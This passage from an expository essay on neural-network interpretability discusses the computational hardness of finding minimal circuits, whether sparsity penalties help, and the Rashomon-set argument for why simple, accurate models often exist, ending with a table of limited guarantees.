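They think the difference between a circuit working on one input and working on all inputs partly explains why a circuit can seem faithful in tests and fail elsewhere, as the pronoun circuits in sparse language models did. It is also hard to find the smallest set of neurons whose removal changes an answer, or a small set that includes at least one neuron from every sufficient circuit.

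### Whether limits on size help

Since penalties reduce the number or size of a network's weights, they might be expected to make these questions easier. Most such limits do not help:

- **Depth.** All of Barceló and colleagues' hardness results for networks hold with a small, fixed number of layers. Adolfi and colleagues show that one hidden layer is enough to make it hard to find a small set of inputs that settles the answer.
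- **Size of the weights.** If the weights are small whole numbers, counting combinations becomes fast for a linear model, but it remains #P-complete for a network.
- **Few edges per node.** The museum network is already sparse in this sense. Adolfi and colleagues likewise prove that finding the smallest circuit is hard using networks with four layers, in which every nonzero weight is 1 and many neurons have only two inputs.

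Depth does make some difference on a finer measure of difficulty. Barceló and colleagues compared networks by how the difficulty grows when the number of changes, k, is small. Under a further standard assumption, and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, they prove that questions about networks with 6 layers are strictly easier to answer than questions about networks with 36. The result does not show that the questions are easy for 6 layers, or that they are easier for 6 layers than for 7.

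Limiting the total number of neurons clearly helps, as does limiting depth and width together, which amounts to the same thing. With 20 hidden neurons, there are 1,048,576 possible subsets, and a computer can test them all. It could not do so for the 74,160 nodes in which Zhang looked for class circuits. Removing nodes until few remain can therefore guarantee answers to these questions in a way that removing some of the edges from a large network cannot.

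Less ambitious searches can be fast even for large networks. One is for neurons that exceed a given threshold on every picture of a dog in a sample and stay below it on every other picture. Another is for what Adolfi and colleagues call a quasi-minimal circuit, which reproduces the network's answer and contains at least one neuron known to be essential. One way to find such a circuit is to delete neurons in any order until the answer first changes, then put the last one back, but the result may contain hundreds of unnecessary neurons. Adolfi and colleagues argue that a popular automated method, which removes components one at a time when doing so hardly changes the network's behaviour, is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits but probably cannot find minimal ones.

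These theorems concern only the worst case, and trained networks might have a structure that makes the questions easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Methods that are slow in the worst case can still work well in practice, and researchers can prove facts about individual networks, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* does for image models. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that computing time is the right definition of interpretability, since most definitions refer to human judgement.

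### From the best network to the trained one

Even if the network with the lowest objective were always the clearest, training might not find it. Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, for example, kept more edges than they needed when trained from some random starts. A network with 40 edges can compute parity, but training with an L1 penalty is not guaranteed to find it. Training can also lower some penalties by rescaling weights without changing the function the network computes.

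A more thorough search is often impractical. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, point out that finding the best sparse model can be NP-hard even for decision trees and for linear models with whole-number weights. In some cases, no fast method even finds a model close to the best one.

The task may also have no simple solution. There are 2^1,048,576 different yes-or-no functions of 20 bits, because each of the 1,048,576 possible inputs can have either answer. But there are fewer than 2^8,001 texts of up to 1,000 characters, if each character takes eight bits. Almost all of these functions therefore have no description that short, whether in English, as a formula or as a list of a network's edges. If the task is to compute one of them, a penalty can't make the network that simple without causing it to give some wrong answers.

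But real tasks are not random choices from this list. Doctors, for instance, can often predict a patient's outcome fairly well from a few measurements. There are good reasons to expect that many tasks have simple solutions, but how many do is an empirical question.

### Why a simple model often exists anyway

Cynthia Rudin and her colleagues at Duke University have made the most developed case for this. It starts from the observation that many different models often fit the same data almost equally well. Statisticians call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which four people give different accounts of the same crime. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error on the training data is within some small margin, θ, of the lowest possible:

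error(f) ≤ lowest error + θ

With θ = 0.01, a model belongs to the set if its error rate is at most one percentage point above the lowest. The Rashomon ratio is the share of all models considered that belong to this set. If the ratio is large, good models are common, so at least one of them is likely to be simple too.

Semenova and colleagues illustrate this with 100,000 possible models, supposing that the simple ones are a random selection from them. If 1% of the 100,000 are nearly as accurate as the best model, 526 simple models are enough to give at least a 99% chance that one or more of them is that accurate. If 5% are, 104 simple models are enough. Simple models are not really a random selection, as Semenova and colleagues acknowledge, but they may be spread through the full set in a similar way.

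Semenova and colleagues also prove a version without random selection. It requires that the loss change smoothly from one model to a similar one, and that every good complex model have a simple one close to it. If the Rashomon set is also large enough, it must contain several simple models. They say most of these conditions are difficult to verify in practice.

They do offer an easy check. If several standard methods, such as a network, a linear model and a set of decision trees, reach similar accuracy on the same data without overfitting, the Rashomon set may well be large, and searching for an interpretable model is worth the effort. The sepsis data fits this pattern, since logistic regression predicted ventilation nearly as well as the network with a fairly strong tree penalty.

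It was less clear why good models should be so common. Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, trace this partly to randomness in the outcomes. Whether someone develops a disease or repays a loan depends on events that no dataset records. If a model is wrong for 10% of people and chance flips 20% of the outcomes, the model will seem to be wrong for 26%. On a test of 100 people, the typical random error in the measured error rate rises from 3.0 to 4.4 percentage points.

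With so much noise, complex models overfit, and an analyst who checks them on held-out data will switch to simpler ones. Semenova and colleagues simulated this by adding noise to four real datasets and using cross-validation, a standard way of testing on held-out data, to choose the depth of a decision tree. The chosen depth fell as noise increased. On 19 datasets, they also found that good models make up a larger share of simpler model classes, so an analyst who has switched to a simpler class may be able to simplify further.

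One of their proofs shows that in ridge regression (linear regression with an L2 penalty), adding random noise to the inputs has the same effect as strengthening the penalty and increases the Rashomon ratio.

The argument is persuasive for the data it was developed for, tables about people in fields such as medicine, lending and criminal justice, where outcomes are noisy and inputs have names. The argument is weaker for images and text. For example, there is hardly any noise in which quotation mark should close a Python string, so noise gives no reason to expect a simple rule, even though one exists.

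It also has little bearing on edge and node penalties in particular. In the theorems, a "simpler" model is one from a smaller class, such as linear models with few whole-number weights, and models from a smaller class are not always easier to read. A network penalty may not lead to such a model even if one exists. The share of good networks is also hard to measure, because rewriting a model with different or extra parameters can change the apparent size of the Rashomon set, as Semenova and colleagues note.

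The counterexamples, such as parity and hash functions, do not contradict this argument, because they show that exceptions exist but not that they are common. If a penalty made 95 out of 100 networks easier to read, the other five would refute the guarantee, but most people would still want to use the penalty.

### Where a limited guarantee holds

Guarantees are possible if they use a narrow measure of interpretability and cover only certain tasks or networks. Several of the guarantees below assume that training finds the lowest possible value of the objective, which is rarely certain for a neural network.

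| Condition | What then holds | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| The yardstick is the quantity the researcher limits, such as the number of edges | The network meets the limit | Whether meeting it helps a reader |
| The network has very few neurons in total | A computer can find the smallest circuit by testing every subset | Whether the circuit makes sense to a person |
| The model is linear, or is itself a decision tree | Some questions about a prediction have fast answers | Other questions, which differ between the two |
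| A smooth network of the chosen design generated the data, and training uses the adaptive group lasso | With enough data, the network uses exactly the right inputs (Dinh and Ho) | How the network combines them |
| The network has one input and one hidden layer, and the penalty includes the biases | The best exact fit has fewer bends than there are data points (Boursier and Flammarion) | Networks with many inputs or layers |
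| Good models are common, the loss is smooth, and simple models lie close to complex ones | Simple, accurate models exist (Semenova and colleagues) | How to find one, and whether a penalty would |
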